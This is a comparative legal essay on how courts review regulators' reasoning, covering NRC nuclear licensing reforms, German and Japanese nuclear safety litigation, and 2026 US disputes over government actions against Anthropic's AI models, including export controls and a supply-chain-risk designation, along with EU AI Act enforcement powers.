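The order required the NRC to finish revising its rules by late November 2026, but the NRC has not kept to that timetable. More than a dozen rules had planned completion dates in 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), a schedule compiled in September by a group that supports advanced reactors. The delay may help the NRC in court. The revised rules have to satisfy the APA, as Winston & Strawn's *Reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) points out, and an agency that takes a few more months to answer serious comments is easier to defend than one that skips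 them.

### Defending a decision made to a deadline

A deadline doesn't lower the legal standard for a licence. If the NRC has to find that a plant provides adequate protection, it can't defend a licence in court by saying it ran out of time to make the finding. A deadline set by executive order is an especially weak excuse, because a president can't use an executive order to change what Congress requires.

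Suppose that sixteen months into a review, a valve in a new design sticks during a test. The staff want another six months of testing, but the deadline is two months away. The NRC could miss the deadline and run the tests. It could refuse the licence because the applicant has not shown that the valve works. It could approve construction and require the applicant to resolve the problem before the plant operates, as the Supreme Court allowed in 1961. It could also approve the plant and explain why a stuck valve would do no harm. A court could uphold any of these decisions if the evidence supported it. But if the NRC approved operation without mentioning the valve, a challenger could cite the staff's request for more time as proof that the agency had ignored an important problem.

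The deadline could therefore lead to more refusals as well as less thoroughly reasoned approvals. An applicant refused for missing evidence can also go to court, and the NRC would have to explain why that evidence mattered.

A deadline is easier to defend for an environmental review than for a safety finding. In 2023 Congress limited most environmental impact statements to two years and 150 pages, but it has set no similar page limit for the reasons behind a safety finding. Judges have also become more willing to accept an agency's decision to stop studying an issue, as they did in *Beyond Nuclear*.

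Leaving out an analysis to save time can also cause delays later. If the omission saves six months, and losing in court would cause a delay of 26 months, the length of the 2012 halt, the shortcut saves time on average only if it raises the chance of losing by less than about 23 percentage points. This overstates the risk for a single licence, because a court might remand without vacating, and the 2012 halt delayed most projects by less than 26 months. But when the NRC takes a shortcut in a generic rule, one loss can affect every applicant who relied on the rule.

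### One study for many new reactors

In April 2026 the NRC adopted a generic environmental impact statement for new reactors, similar to the one it already used for licence renewals. The rule, which took effect on 26 May, covers 119 issues. The NRC settled 100 of them in advance, left 17 to be resolved for each project, and treated the other two, both about electromagnetic fields, as not applicable because the science is uncertain. These figures come from Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC's Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects*.

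The statement works for reactors of any design because it sets limits on the plant and its site. For noise, the assumed limit is 65 decibels. If a reactor stays below that and the company finds no significant new information, the company can rely on the NRC's general conclusion that the noise has a small impact. If the reactor is louder, the company has to study the issue itself.

This shortens the reasoning in each licensing decision, but the NRC still had to do the reasoning once. A court can check both the general study and the agency's claim that a given plant fits the study's assumptions. The arrangement is sound if the limits cover the plants that rely on them.

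Severe accidents are the most doubtful case. The NRC's final rule treats them as a settled issue, though its draft did not. For licence renewals, the agency could draw on decades of experience with existing plants, but some of the new designs have never run commercially. The NRC will need to show that its assumptions rest on good evidence about those designs, and that each applicant meets them. The sixty days for challenging the rule directly ended in June, so neighbours will mostly have to argue that a particular plant doesn't meet the rule's assumptions.

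### Leaving out effects altogether

On 7 July 2026 the NRC proposed a much more radical change. The agency would study only the environmental effects it has the legal power to address, mainly those of radiation. It would no longer consider dust, noise, ordinary air and water pollution, or most damage to wildlife during construction (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026, *NRC Proposes Sweeping NEPA Overhaul*). In most cases, it would compare granting the licence only with refusing it. The NRC would also stop publishing draft environmental statements for comment.

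Some parts of the proposal only set time limits, such as one year for shorter assessments and two years for full statements. (A statement that took the full two years would miss the President's 18-month deadline for the licence.) The narrower definition of "effects" would shorten the reasoning itself, because the NRC would no longer reach any conclusion on the excluded subjects.

The NRC relies on *Seven County*. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) adds that the D.C. Circuit appeared to endorse several of the agency's principles in *Beyond Nuclear*, two weeks after the proposal came out. But in *Beyond Nuclear* the NRC had studied the accidents themselves. The disputed effects in *Seven County* came from separate projects, whereas dust from building a reactor comes from the project that the NRC is licensing.

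The NRC's best answer is that it has no power to prevent the dust, so studying it would not affect the decision. However, the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar argument in *Calvert Cliffs* in 1971. The AEC had long maintained that it had no authority over environmental harm other than radiation, and the court held that NEPA had given every agency responsibility for such harm. The Supreme Court's later decisions may have weakened that holding, but the NRC's argument would depend on the meaning of a statute, which judges have decided for themselves since *Loper Bright*.

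The attorneys general of 14 states and Harris County, Texas, objected to the proposal in August. In their *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026), they quoted the NRC's own analysis, which listed lost information and "reduced public confidence" among the disadvantages of the change. They argued that the NRC had not considered how the proposal would combine with the agency's other new rules, or studied enough alternatives.

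The admission about costs probably won't defeat the rule. An agency may choose a policy with disadvantages if it acknowledges them and explains why the benefits justify them, and hiding them would have been worse. The states' argument about combined effects may be stronger, because if the NRC defends each rule by pointing to safeguards that another rule removes, its explanation will contradict the evidence.

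Ending draft statements could also weaken the NRC's defence of individual licences. The agency won *Beyond Nuclear* partly because it had answered objections to its draft's treatment of ageing and storms. Without a draft, outside experts would find it harder to spot a mistake before the decision, and the NRC might first have to address the mistake in court, when it is too late to add reasons. Kriha and colleagues expect lawsuits if the NRC adopts the rule as proposed, and warn that the first companies to rely on it will face the most uncertainty. The NRC planned to finish the rule in February 2027.

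A narrower NRC review may save developers less work than it seems to. Other statutes still protect endangered species and historic sites, and K&L Gates notes that other agencies may have to produce the environmental analysis the NRC leaves out.

### Borrowing another department's conclusions

The Departments of Energy and War (formerly Defense) can authorise demonstration reactors without an NRC licence. In the 2025 order, Trump wanted the NRC to approve designs that these departments had tested, and not to revisit risks they had already addressed. Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) reported that critics said the administration was reducing the NRC's independence.

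The NRC's final rule, in force since 25 November 2026, is more cautious. A company can cite an earlier authorisation as evidence that its design works, but it must show how that authorisation satisfies the NRC's requirements and address any differences in design, site, hazards or safety assumptions. Newsroom America reports that the NRC will still evaluate the safety of each commercial project independently.

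If the NRC applies the rule in this way, it can shorten its reviews without weakening its reasoning. It has no reason to repeat a good experiment just because another department paid for it. Suppose a small reactor runs for a year in the Idaho desert, and its cooling system works every time the operators cut the power. The NRC can use those results when a company wants to build the same reactor near a city. But it can't reuse the conclusion that an accident would harm few people, because that depended on the reactor being in the desert.

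Courts have objected before when an agency let another body's approval replace its own judgment. In *Calvert Cliffs*, the AEC planned to accept other agencies' certificates that a plant met their pollution standards, without weighing the remaining damage itself. The D.C. Circuit held that NEPA did not allow this, because a certificate showed only that the plant met a minimum standard. In a 2006 case about a dam in Washington State, the same court held that an agency may rely on another agency's expert opinion but must not adopt it blindly.

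The Nuclear Innovation Alliance supports the new route, but thinks the reform will last only if it visibly reinforces the NRC's independence. In practice, the NRC should identify which of the other department's results it used, explain why they apply to the new plant, and put the underlying data in the record. That could be difficult if the Department of War keeps some of its tests secret. If a licence cited only the earlier approval, a court would have no NRC reasoning to review.

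## Do German and Japanese courts look harder at nuclear safety?

German and Japanese courts, like American ones, leave the assessment of nuclear risk mainly to the regulator. But German courts check more closely whether the regulator investigated enough, and have struck down licences when it had not. Japanese courts expect the regulator to begin by showing that its review was reasonable. Residents there have won cases in the lower courts and then lost them on appeal.

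### Kalkar and the risk that remains

In December 1972 German authorities issued the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. Germany's Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The appeal court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

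In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the vague wording of the Atomic Energy Act because it thought this wording protected people better than fixed rules would. Parliament could have told regulators to apply generally recognised technical rules. A court can check these fairly easily by finding out what most engineers accept, but they lag behind new research. Parliament could also have chosen the "state of the art", which doesn't require general acceptance. The Act went further and tied the standard to current science. If researchers discover that a type of steel cracks sooner than expected, the standard for new licences tightens at once, without a new statute.

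The court held that the Act requires the best possible protection, and that the worse the harm would be, the less likely it must be. Because no regulator can rule out every accident with absolute certainty, the court accepted that the public has to live with a "residual risk" beyond what practical reason can exclude. The Act left the executive to decide what kind of risk, and how much, is acceptable.

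The German standard from the Kalkar reactor case, "best possible protection", sounds stricter than the American "adequate protection", but both leave the regulator to decide how much risk is tolerable.

### Wyhl and the two halves of a risk decision

The next major case concerned a plant that a utility wanted to build at Wyhl, a village on the upper Rhine. In 1977 a trial court in Freiburg blocked it because the design had no shield in case the reactor's pressure vessel burst, in effect deciding an engineering question itself. A higher court reversed that decision, and in December 1985 the Federal Administrative Court, Germany's highest court for disputes with public authorities, upheld the reversal. It ruled that the executive was responsible for both investigating and assessing risks.

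Courts have treated Kalkar and Wyhl as a single line of authority ever since. A court hearing a challenge to the Biblis plant cited them together in a 2008 letter. The claimants quoted that letter in a brief posted on the website of IPPNW, a doctors' group that opposes nuclear power.

The Schleswig-Holsteinisches Oberverwaltungsgericht (2013), the higher administrative court of Germany's northernmost state, explained how judges apply the test. They first ask whether the authority had enough data and took account of the science available when it decided. The authority must consider theoretical calculations as well as engineering experience, draw on every scientifically defensible view, and make cautious assumptions where knowledge is lacking. If its investigation meets this standard, judges can reject its conclusion only if it is arbitrary.

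If most hydrologists expected the worst flood at a site to reach nine metres but a respectable minority expected eleven, a German court would ask whether the authority had dealt with the minority's work and whether its assumptions were cautious enough to allow for the disagreement. The court would not decide which estimate was right, but it could annul the licence if the authority had never looked at the minority's work.

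### Brunsbüttel

In November 2003, Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection licensed the storage of up to 80 casks of spent fuel for forty years beside the Brunsbüttel nuclear plant. A man who lived about six kilometres away sued because he feared that terrorists might crash an airliner into the building or fire an anti-tank weapon at the casks.

He lost in 2007, but the following year the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2008) set that judgment aside and sent the case back. It held that neighbours could rely on the Act's requirement of protection against attacks, and that neither scenario was remote enough to count as residual risk. The authority therefore had to show that the store gave the necessary protection.

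In June 2013 the Schleswig court cancelled the licence because of several gaps in the authority's investigation. One was that the authority's crash study left out the Airbus A380, a very large airliner not yet in service in 2003. The judges pointed out that Lufthansa had ordered fifteen A380s in 2001 and that the licence would run for decades. The authority's experts said they had received detailed design data only in November 2005, but they had not asked the manufacturer until that autumn. Magazines had already published the aircraft's weight, dimensions and tank positions, which would have been enough for a rough estimate.

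The judges did not accept the authority's view that the results for smaller aircraft were so far below the danger level that an A380 would not change the conclusion. An A380 is about 60% heavier than an A340, the large airliner the authority compared it with, and carries about 50% more fuel. A small change in one input can also cause a sudden jump in damage, for example if a wall that withstands one impact collapses under a slightly heavier one. At the hearing, the authority itself put the difference between the two aircraft at a factor of 560.

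A second gap concerned the fire after a crash. To estimate how much fuel would get into the building, the experts used a figure that covered all but the worst 20% of cases. One of them explained that their other assumptions were already cautious and that they had wanted to avoid excessive caution overall. The court found no scientific basis for leaving out the worst cases, and noted that a related German guideline covers 95% of cases. Justice O'Connor had accepted much the same argument as the expert's in *Baltimore Gas*, the 1983 case about nuclear waste.

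The authority had also checked only the German guideline for evacuation, finding that neighbours would receive less than 100 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) in seven days. It had not checked the guidelines for longer relocation, which are 30 millisieverts in a month or 100 in a year. These include radiation from contaminated ground, so a family might not need to evacuate in the first week but could still lose its home later. A Bavarian court had accepted the evacuation figure alone in a similar case in 2006, so a challenger could not rely on every German court being this strict.

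The study of anti-tank weapons relied on test firings from 1992. By 2003 armies had bought weapons that could pierce thicker armour and be reloaded faster. One French system could penetrate 900 millimetres, while an older Russian grenade could penetrate 600. The court thought that terrorists might well obtain such weapons during the forty-year licence.

None of this showed that the store was dangerous. At the hearing an expert gave a quick estimate that long-term doses would be far below the relocation guideline. The court cancelled the licence anyway, because under German law a challenger doesn't have to show that a proper investigation would have changed the decision. To predict what the authority would have done, the judges would have to assess the risk themselves, which *Wyhl* doesn't let them do. They can disregard a gap in the investigation only if it is obviously irrelevant, for example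 because it concerns a purely academic question.

### What secrecy did to the case

Much of the evidence about attacks was secret. The court received redacted reports and only a short note about a later study of the A380. German procedure allowed the Federal Administrative Court to read secret documents to decide whether the authority could lawfully withhold them, but the judges hearing the case could not use them as evidence.

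Secrecy hurt the authority's case, but the court overturned the licence mainly because of problems it could see in what the authority had disclosed or admitted. These concerned the A380, the fuel calculation, the missing relocation figures and the old weapons. The court also accepted some conclusions despite the blacked-out passages. For example, the impact speed the experts had assumed was hidden, but the judges were persuaded that the method was cautious because the experts had consulted pilots, used flight simulators and considered reported speeds of up to 260 metres per second on 11 September 2001.

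The judges did not need to resolve doubts about the number of attackers, because the other gaps were enough to decide the case against the authority. The public part of the weapons study mentioned "one or more" intruders, and the authority would not disclose how many casks it assumed they would hit. The judges said that if the case had depended on this, they would have resolved the doubt against the authority, even though secrecy made it hard for the authority to prove its point.

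The day before the judgment, the authority tried to fill one gap by formally deciding that the store needed no extra protection against an A380 crash. It relied on a secret 2010 study that predicted a dose of only 0.0014 millisieverts at the nearest home. German law allows this kind of repair during a lawsuit, provided the authority makes a formal decision and doesn't leave the explanation to its lawyers. The judges doubted the study because it adapted calculations for smaller aircraft instead of modelling the A380 directly. They did not decide whether the new decision had filled the gap, since the other gaps remained.

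In January 2015 the Federal Administrative Court refused to allow an appeal, which made the cancellation final. There was nowhere else to put the casks, so they stayed in the building under an order from the state's nuclear supervisors while the operator sought a new licence.

In 2021, Parliament responded to the dispute over attacks by amending the Atomic Energy Act to state expressly that the executive is responsible for assessing them and deciding what protection is necessary. In *Wyhl*, the court had already said much the same about nuclear risks in general. The amendment makes it harder for a court to question how cautious the authority should be, but an authority that has not investigated an obvious form of attack would still struggle to defend its assessment.

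### Ikata and the duty to go first

Japan's main test comes from a case about the first reactor at Ikata, on the island of Shikoku. Residents challenged the permit the government granted in 1972, and the Supreme Court ruled against them in October 1992. The regulator had relied on a committee of experts, and the court held that judges should ask whether anything in the regulator's judgment was unreasonable instead of repeating the safety review.

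In Japan, a permit is unlawful if the safety standards behind it are unreasonable, or if the regulator relied on experts who made an error or omission too serious to overlook in applying them. Judges apply current scientific knowledge, so a permit that looked sound in 1972 could fail twenty years later because seismologists had learned more about earthquakes. German courts normally judge a licence by what the authority could have known when it issued it.

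In principle, the residents must prove that the regulator's judgment was unreasonable. But the Supreme Court recognised that the regulator holds all the documents from the safety review. The regulator must therefore first show, with evidence, that its standards and its review were reasonable. If it doesn't, the court will presume they were unreasonable.

For the reactor beside the river, a Japanese regulator would have to produce its flood standard and explain how it concluded that the levee would hold. The neighbour could win without hiring a hydrologist if the regulator produced nothing, but would have to find a serious mistake in the regulator's analysis if it was plausible.

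Residents usually lose at this last step. The 1992 decision also limited the court's review to the reactor's basic design, excluding later matters such as waste disposal. Before 2020, residents had won a permit case only once, in 2003, when a high court declared the permit for the Monju fast breeder reactor void. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2005.

### Ohi and the average earthquake

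After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan created a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), and adopted stricter standards. In 2017 the NRA approved changes to two reactors at Ohi, on the Sea of Japan coast, under those standards. The operator, Kansai Electric, had to calculate the strongest shaking the plant should be able to withstand. One step used a formula that estimates an earthquake's size from the area of the fault that causes it.

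The formula gives an average. Suppose faults of a certain area have produced earthquakes with an average size of 10 on some scale and a range of 5 to 20. A plant that can withstand only the average might not withstand the next one. Under the NRA's own guidelines, reviewers were supposed to consider this scatter.

On 4 December 2020 the Osaka District Court revoked the approval because the NRA had failed to consider whether to add a margin to the average. In the words of Adnkronos' *Osaka High Court Backs Safety Approval for Oi N-Reactors* (2026), the court found "unforgivable errors and omissions" in the NRA's review, a finding that closely follows the *Ikata* test. The court did not calculate the right margin or find that the reactors would fail in an earthquake. This was the first time a court had revoked an approval under the new standards.

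The government appealed on 17 December, which stopped the ruling from taking effect, according to *News Watch*, a bulletin from CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power. Argus Media's *Tokyo defends nuclear programme with court order appeal* reported that Kansai Electric could keep operating the reactors until the lawsuit ended.

On 28 May 2026 the Osaka High Court reversed the decision and dismissed the claim of the 116 plaintiffs, most of them local residents. It found nothing unreasonable in the NRA's judgment, because the calculation had used cautious data.

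The two courts disagreed about whether caution at one stage of a calculation can replace caution at another. In the formula for Ohi, the size of the earthquake grows with the square of the fault's area, so deliberately overstating the area by 40% nearly doubles the predicted earthquake (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96). In the example above, this would raise the prediction from 10 to almost 20 and cover nearly all the scatter. But if the fault really is as large as the operator assumed, 20 is only the average for its size, and no margin is left. The High Court's approach can therefore be sound, but the NRA should be able to show how much of the scatter its cautious data covered.

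The NRA deleted the sentence about scatter from its guidelines in June 2022, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka High Court Backs Safety Approval for Oi N-Reactors*. Future challengers can no longer quote it, although earthquakes still vary as much as before. *論説 大飯原発訴訟 安全神話の復活を憂う*, an editorial on the 2026 ruling in the regional newspaper 山陰中央新報, expressed concern about a new "safety myth". Many Japanese people use this term for the belief before 2011 that a serious accident could not happen.

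### Stopping the operator instead

Japanese residents can also bring a civil suit against the company that runs a plant, arguing that the plant threatens their lives. They ask the judge to stop the plant, not to cancel its permit. An injunction can take effect at once. In March 2016 a court in Otsu barred the operation of two reactors at the Takahama plant, one of which was running at the time. The Osaka High Court lifted the order a year later.

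The Hiroshima High Court also reversed itself on Ikata's third reactor. It sided with residents in January 2020, but World Nuclear News' *Mixed court rulings for Japanese reactors* reports that the court overturned its own injunction in March 2021, after the operator argued that the plant was safe from earthquakes and volcanoes. On the same day, a court in Mito barred the Tokai 2 plant from running because evacuation plans for the area were inadequate. These cases show that Japanese trial judges are sometimes willing to stop a reactor that the regulator has approved, but higher courts have often disagreed with them.

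Japanese courts have been less receptive to claims for damages from the state over the Fukushima accident. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that the state was not liable. *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026) reports that the Osaka District Court followed that ruling on 2 September 2026 in a case brought by 221 evacuees. The court ordered the plant's operator to pay some of them a total of about 90 million yen, but rejected their claim against the state because stricter regulation would probably not have prevented the accident. A claim for damages requires that causal link, whereas a court can cancel a permit without finding that a better review would have prevented any harm.

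### Comparing the three tests

| | United States | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to explain | The agency must give its reasons when it decides, and the challenger must show that they are inadequate | The challenger must raise a credible gap, and facts that stay unproven then count against the authority | The regulator must first show that its review was reasonable, and the residents must then find a serious flaw |
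| Does secrecy count against the regulator? | Usually not, because judges can often read secret evidence in private | It can, if the court cannot check a fact that decides the case | *Ikata* set no special rule, but a regulator that shows too little risks the presumption against it |
| Does a gap cancel the licence? | Sometimes, since a court may remand without vacating and can overlook harmless mistakes | Yes, unless the gap is obviously irrelevant or the authority repairs it in time | Only if the flaw is serious and the regulator relied on it |

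The different burden could have mattered in *Beyond Nuclear*, the 2026 American case about ageing reactors, where the challengers had offered no estimate of the added risk. The man at Brunsbüttel had to show that an A380 crash was plausible and that the authority had not properly examined it, but he did not have to calculate its effect. The comparison is imperfect, because *Beyond Nuclear* concerned an environmental study and Brunsbüttel concerned a condition for the licence.

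The German treatment of secrecy can be unfair to an authority that has good reasons it can't reveal. The opposite rule would be worse, because an authority could then win by classifying its weakest evidence. It would be better to let the judges read the documents. Where that is impossible, an authority can sometimes explain how it reached a number without revealing the number, as the impact speeds at Brunsbüttel show.

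Germany is the strictest of the three about the effect of a gap. Japanese judges can declare a permit unlawful but leave it in force if cancelling it would seriously harm the public interest, an option similar to remand without vacatur. Even in Germany, cancelling a licence may have little practical effect, as with the casks at Brunsbüttel. The effect was much greater at Mülheim-Kärlich, a reactor near Koblenz that had run for only about a year before a court decision stopped it in 1988. The authorities issued a new permit, but in 1998 the Federal Administrative Court upheld its cancellation because they had not properly investigated the earthquake risk, and the reactor never ran again.

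## Can a court review a government decision on a frontier AI model today?

No federal law in the United States requires a company to get approval before it releases a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Courts therefore have nothing like a reactor licence to review. But in 2026 the government made several decisions about particular models and the company that made them, and two courts examined whether the reasons for one of those decisions were good enough.

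A court can review a reactor licence because the NRC makes a final decision, applies a statutory standard and gives written reasons, and because the law specifies where challengers can sue. Most current arrangements for AI lack at least one of these features.

### A voluntary review

President Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May 2026, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had telephoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly relayed an industry worry that a voluntary review of new models could become a licensing system.

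Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It tells agencies to create a classified process for testing how good AI models are at cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The leaked May draft had a 90-day window. Under section 3(c), this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

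This leaves a court with very little to review. Under *Bennett v. Spear*, a 1997 Supreme Court decision, an agency's action is final if the agency has finished deciding and legal consequences follow. An NSA finding that a model is above the threshold might meet the first condition but probably not the second, because the developer can release the model anyway. The threshold is classified. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and the order doesn't require them to give reasons. Section 5(c) says the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Executive orders usually include this provision, and it wouldn't protect an agency that later took an action with legal force.

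The agencies were supposed to design the details within sixty days. Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, pointed out on 13 October that the administration had still not published the framework. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system and lists basic facts that outsiders don't know, including which models it covers.

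Suppose an official calls a developer and asks it to delay a model's release by another month, and the developer agrees because it wants to keep its federal contracts. The review was voluntary in name only, but there is no order to challenge and no record to examine, and the company with the clearest right to sue has decided not to. If the developer refused and then lost a contract, it could at least challenge that loss. A member of the public who thought the government should have objected to the release would have an even weaker case, because courts presume that they can't review a refusal to enforce the law, and here the agencies have no law to enforce.

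### The Fable and Mythos directive

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power. Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that a particular export needs a licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic reportedly had ninety minutes to comply. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* records that it disabled both models for all customers.

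The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Standing's *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026) reports that the government believed somebody had found a "jailbreak" for Fable 5, a way around the model's safeguards, but that the letter gave no details. If so, Anthropic knew roughly what the government was worried about but could not easily show that the worry was mistaken.

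The directive was a final decision with legal consequences. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps most such decisions out of court. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions under that Act from most of the APA, including the duty to state briefly the grounds for a denial and the whole chapter on judicial review. A company therefore can't ask a court to set aside an "is informed" letter as arbitrary and capricious. Commerce's rules require the department to give written reasons when it intends to refuse a licence application, but the company can appeal only to a senior official in the same department.

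A company can still bring two kinds of claim. The first is a constitutional claim, which courts assume they can hear unless a statute clearly rules this out. The second is a claim that Commerce went beyond its powers, though this rarely works. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on an export blacklist. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the APA was unavailable and found that the company was unlikely to show the clear violation of the statute that it needed.

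Anthropic might have had a better argument than the textile company. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* reports that the letter cited section 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technologies. That section applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include a public comment period. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee that the Anthropic decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). If the government had never identified models like Fable through the process in the statute, Anthropic could have argued that Commerce skipped a required step.

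Commerce could have replied that the letter also relied on a regulation, section 744.22(b), which covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. That regulation seems poorly suited to an order that applied to every foreign national in the world, but a judge looking only for a clear excess of power might not examine that question closely.

On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again to say that a licence was "no longer required", as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. The restriction had lasted 18 days. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide another case brought by Anthropic, even on an expedited schedule. Courts can sometimes rule on a dispute that is already over, if it is likely to happen again and always ends too soon for review. But by then the company has lost the weeks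 when it most needed a ruling, and it may not want to reopen the argument.

### Two courts and one designation

The other case concerned Anthropic's contracts with the Department of War, which barred the department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the department demanded terms permitting all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March.

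The government relied on two statutes, each with its own route to court. Anthropic could challenge the designation made under section 3252 in an ordinary trial court under the APA. Challenges under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit and must be filed within sixty days. Both statutes require a written determination that the action is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Two courts therefore reviewed much the same reasons and reached opposite results.

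Anthropic won first in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole rationale came from a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence.

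Hegseth had signed the required statement about less intrusive measures, but Lin found no discussion of any in the record. The department could, for example, have used its normal procedures to stop buying Claude. She inferred that Hegseth had stated the conclusion without making the judgment behind it.

The department's explanation also changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. By 24 March he relied only on the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future update. It also became undisputed that the company had no access to its models once they ran on national security systems. Lin also thought the stated reasons were a pretext. Michael produced his memorandum one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the result, and the day after the designation became final he told Anthropic that they were "very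 close" to a new contract.

The government's lawyers argued that predicting supply-chain risk was within the department's special expertise, so review had to be "most deferential". Justice O'Connor wrote almost exactly this about nuclear waste in 1983. Lin replied that the designation failed even under maximum deference, because nobody had given a reason to suspect sabotage. She vacated it and refused to leave it in place while the department reconsidered, because the errors were serious and the government had not shown that vacatur would cause any harm.

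Less than a month later, Anthropic lost *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) in the D.C. Circuit by two votes to one. Judge Katsas found "ample support" for the department's conclusion. The outcomes differed partly because the statutes differ. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. On that reading, Anthropic's open practice of training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the 2018 law was also limited to subversive and deceptive acts.

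The two courts are harder to reconcile on the quality of the reasons:

- **Control over the model.** Lin noted that Anthropic couldn't reach a model after delivery, and she found no reason to suspect that it would sabotage a new version. The majority answered that the department would need new versions, since it can't use AI systems "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each one through training.
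- **Less intrusive measures.** Lin found no sign that Hegseth had considered any. The majority accepted that he had wanted a "clean break" to avoid the delay and uncertainty of examining every contractor's use of Claude.
- **Late notice.** Lin thought Hegseth might have changed his mind if Anthropic had been able to respond first. The majority considered any mistake harmless, because Anthropic had since responded and the department had refused on 3 June to reconsider.

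The majority's answer on control is persuasive, because a supplier that trains every new version of a product has continuing influence over it. Its answer on alternatives is weaker. A clean break is a sensible reason, but under the *Chenery* rule it has to be Hegseth's own reason, not one the judges worked out for him. The department's papers from March to June may contain that reason, though Lin found only boilerplate in the record before her. On late notice, the majority could point to a refusal to reconsider, but an official who has already announced a decision publicly may be less willing to change it.

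CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, emphasises in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority gave the department "more deference" because the case involved national security. The government is likely to say that many decisions about frontier models also involve national security.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The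 designation under the 2018 law stands for now.

Both cases were about what the government buys and whom its contractors may work with. Neither court had to decide whether Claude was safe enough for the public. But the judges could follow the technical dispute within months because Congress had defined the risk, required a written determination and provided a way to challenge it in court. Lin also showed that an agency can't always avoid review by acting informally. Hegseth's announcement had banned military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government argued that the ban wasn't a final decision because he had no power to impose it. Lin held that it was final anyway because he had told companies to comply immediately.

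### The European Commission's powers

The European Union doesn't require approval for new models either, but its AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, make decisions that a court can review. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If a developer breaches its duties, or an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns, the Commission can request that the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

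The Act also sets duties that a court can use as a standard for reviewing a decision, although they are broad. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and let it reply.

The duty to give reasons is wider in EU law than in American law. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU institutions to state the reasons for every legal act, whether it grants or refuses something. The EU's courts can annul a decision solely because the reasons given are inadequate.

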